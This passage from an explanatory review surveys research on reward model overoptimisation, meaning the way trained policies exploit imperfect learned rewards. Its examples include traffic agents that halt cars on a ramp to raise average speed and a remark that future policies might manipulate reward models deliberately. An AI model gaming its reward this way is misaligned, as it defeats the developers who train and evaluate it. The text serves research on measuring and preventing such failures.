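Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Larger reward models did not seem to need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to get past near-chance performance, but the researchers warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to this set-up.

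"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If that were generally true, a held-out test could replace much of the optimisation test. But the reward models all came from one family and learned from one gold model, conditions under which held-out results should be most informative.

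A larger policy made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores.

A KL penalty did not help either, beyond what stopping training early would have done. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalised policy had a higher learned reward than the unpenalised one but no higher gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

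KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because it changes the policy in many ways that don't affect the reward. Even for best-of-n, the KL formula depends only on n, so a reward model that gave random scores would still move the policy 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 without improving anything. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against learned reward, although with reinforcement learning the gold score lagged further behind the learned reward at first and then reached a higher peak. A tester who finds that 6 nats is a safe limit for best-of-n should therefore not apply that limit to PPO.

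### How the safe limit grows with data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineer allows, then in their theoretical model

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

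Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant. The data contain no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. For normally distributed values, the expected best of m draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln m).

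More data makes heavier optimisation safe, but with quickly diminishing returns. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the limit from the data is 3.26σ, and a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 5.3 nats to reach it. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit by only 6%, to 3.46σ, and the useful KL budget by 0.7 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

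With error-free labels, this peak closely followed the predicted √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training sizes, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to √M and 57.1% for growth proportional to M. Growth proportional to ln M explained 99.0%, so it can barely be distinguished from the predicted formula over this range. The researchers also sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The formula then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model.

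Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement could therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons, and an engineer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. Aouad and colleagues also did not use human labels or train policies. Their second optimisation method reweighted existing answers according to the learned reward, which imitates ideal training with a KL penalty.

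### One number for the gap

A pair of curves is hard to compare across many reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce it to a single number. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both curves and calculate

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

The curves coincide when γ is 0. Using the invented values above, suppose the learned reward equals d. Up to d = 2, the area between the curves is 0.67 and the area under the true one is 1.33, so γ is 0.5. Up to d = 4, the areas are 5.33 and 2.67, so γ is 2. The reward model is the same in both calculations, so values of γ are comparable only if the testers optimised equally far. The measure also includes the gap that opens when the true reward rises more slowly than the learned one, even if the true reward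 never falls. If the learned reward always rose twice as fast as the true one, γ would be 1 even though optimisation never did any harm.

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers to each. They used the correctness of the final answer as the true reward, which avoids the weaknesses of a gold model. Reward models with a lower γ tended to give better results with best-of-64 and PPO, where γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in results.

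Measuring γ required generating over 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a held-out test that would predict it. They tried 16 designs, including ones modelled on existing benchmarks. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained for a policy specialised in mathematics and a general one.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Scoring | Mathematics policy | General policy |
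|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 | Right answer scores higher | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Right answer scores higher | 82% | 60% |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Average over all pairs | 41% | 32% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average over all pairs | 89% | 71% |
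| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every right answer beats every wrong one | 94% | 84% |

The design in the top row resembles the mathematics part of the original RewardBench. It was nearly useless here, partly because the correct and incorrect answers differed in obvious ways unrelated to correctness. For example, the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones averaged 407. Answers from several models worked much better than restyled versions of one answer.

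Different designs best predicted γ and PPO results. One design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results, while another that tracked γ more closely explained only 74%. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against choosing benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible, since γ itself depends on the optimisation method and its settings. They recommend using γ to check benchmarks. The best design will also look better than it is, because it was picked from 16 designs using only 14 reward models.

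### Stronger agents that suddenly do worse

A test with a small policy can be dangerously misleading, although Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size might suggest that it is good enough. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained agents with networks that differed in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. The true reward fell as agents became stronger for five of the nine flawed rewards, and the fall was abrupt for four of those.

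In one traffic task, a trained policy controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward is higher when commutes are short, but the flawed reward measures average speed instead. Policies with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the people on the ramp never completed their commutes.

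Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In another traffic task, finer control of acceleration left the flawed reward about the same but reduced the true one. More testing for infection gave the pandemic policy better information but slightly reduced the true reward.

Pan and colleagues' results probably differ from Gao and colleagues' for several reasons. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, at equal distances from their starting points, and both policies started as competent language models. Pan and colleagues' agents started from scratch, and a larger network could find a strategy that a smaller one never found. The flawed rewards in their study were also hand-written, with a specific omission or wrong weight to exploit, whereas a learned reward's errors may be more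 scattered. A tester whose policy must discover new strategies should give the traffic result more weight than the language result.

Checking only whether the two rewards correlate would have taken less work but missed most of these failures. Pan and colleagues scored 30 episodes from each policy with both rewards, and the correlation was usually strongly positive even where stronger agents did worse. They also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report did well on some tasks but performed close to chance on at least one.

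One of the five failures depends on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks scored better on the flawed reward by reducing the patient's health risk, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, though a patient who cared only about health would disagree.

### When to stop

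*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall geometrically. A policy's return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat sides and corners. Training moves through this shape in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. When training reaches a side, it has to follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

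Suppose a robot has 30 units of battery. A delivery uses 2 units and a tour of the building uses 1. The true reward is 1 per delivery and nothing for tours, but the learned reward is 1 for each. Training adds deliveries and tours equally until the robot makes 10 of each and uses the whole battery. After that, it can raise the learned reward only by replacing each delivery with two tours. The robot ends up making 30 tours and no deliveries, which raises the learned reward from 20 to 30 and lowers the true reward from 10 to 0.

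This account leads to a stopping rule. An engineer who knows that the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most θ should stop when

(gain in learned reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the learned reward)

The angle is a STARC-type distance, so it ignores harmless shaping. In the robot example, the rewards are (1, 1) and (1, 0), the angle between them is 45° and the threshold is 1. The learned reward rises by 1.41 per unit of distance before the battery runs out and by 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the right moment. But if the engineer wrongly believed the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.37 and training would continue until the deliveries stopped.

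Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of experiments. The flawed rewards were mixtures of two random ones, so this figure doesn't estimate how often learned rewards fail. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall. An engineer who can occasionally measure the true reward will usually do better by looking for its peak directly.

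For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward must eventually fall as n grows, and introduces a method for choosing an n near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the selection more pessimistic, without retraining the reward model.

Another approach is to update the reward as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate from their reinforcement learning formula that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the policy's internal activations to update part of the reward model at every training step. Testing a frozen reward can underestimate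 how well systems like these perform, but it is still the right test for a reward that an engineer plans to hand to someone else.

### Several reward models instead of one

Averaging five reward networks removed the failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room gridworld. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested a similar approach on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

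The choice of how to combine the models' scores matters when a single model is badly wrong. Suppose four reward models score a bad answer 0 and a fifth scores it 10. The mean is 2, which could still be higher than the mean for a decent answer. Taking the lowest score gives 0. The variance is 16, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives −6.

Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs for 1,000 prompts. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement led to no overoptimisation at that level, but using the mean did when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model. With PPO, using the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced overoptimisation,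 and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five separately pretrained language models. Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied among the 25, but the models disagreed more under optimisation. Two reward models with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time on the dialogue task and one of the summarisation tasks, and their rankings agreed less and less as a policy was trained on one of them.

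Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. But no ensemble removed the problem entirely, because all the members shared some mistakes. Policies trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality.

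Later work supports this more cautious view. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors cancel out on average, the gold score falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the optimum for the biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the judgments of several language models improved at school mathematics and then got worse while its reward kept rising, as it had with a single judge. The only visible benefit of using several judges was a smoother reward curve.

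Ensembles are also useful when a tester has no true reward to compare against. If separately pretrained reward models increasingly disagree about a policy's answers as training goes on, the policy is probably producing answers that the reward models' training data doesn't determine how to score.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods such as DPO train the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The policy still implies a reward for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely training has made that answer. A tester can't freeze this reward in advance, but can vary the strength of the implied KL penalty and have a judge assess the results.

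In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference ones. With all three methods, summary quality rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With weak penalties, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so a tester who evaluated only the finished model would have missed the peak.

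Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant and showed little or no decline with one of the methods. The two results are consistent because in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model. A larger model therefore gives a better reward, which Gao and colleagues also found to reduce overoptimisation.

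Rafailov and colleagues found that the implied reward's accuracy on comparisons barely predicted the quality of the summaries. Among models of the same size, they saw no relationship. For these methods, a held-out test can't replace judging the policy's output at several points in training.

### Errors that the gold model shares

A gold model can only reveal errors that it doesn't make itself. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best answer out of ten was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best out of 30,000 was a rambling description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so heavier optimisation had improved the answer according to the gold model.

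One of Eisenstein and colleagues' judges was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the rewards it judged. To guard against shared errors, they added a judge from another model family that had not been trained on those data. They also point out that an earlier test, which used two reward models trained on separate halves of a dataset, probably understated the problem because both came from similarly pretrained models.

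Even a gold score that perfectly reproduced human labels would not reveal every error, because, as Gao and colleagues note, people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A policy that learned to produce such answers would raise both the learned reward and the gold score, so the two curves would never diverge. Unless a program can check correctness, people should carefully inspect a sample of answers from the highest level of optimisation, even if the gold score is still rising.

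### How far a pass extends

If the true reward is still rising at the highest level of optimisation tested, either the peak is further on or there isn't one. The repaired insulin reward passed at its original training length and failed later. Fitting a curve to predict the peak is less reliable than optimising until it is reached. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula extrapolated well from 6 nats to 10, but nothing in the results for small networks would have predicted that larger ones would learn to park on the ramp. Gao and colleagues also expect their formulas to break down if policies become able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

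How hard to optimise depends on how rare an error the tester wants to find. If a disastrous answer has a probability of one in a thousand, best-of-n needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of including it. If the probability is one in a million, it needs about 3 million. Reinforcement learning can find such an answer with far fewer draws, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, and many small updates can lead to an answer that the starting policy would almost never give. An engineer who plans to train a policy on the reward with reinforcement learning therefore has to test it the same way, for longer than the planned run.
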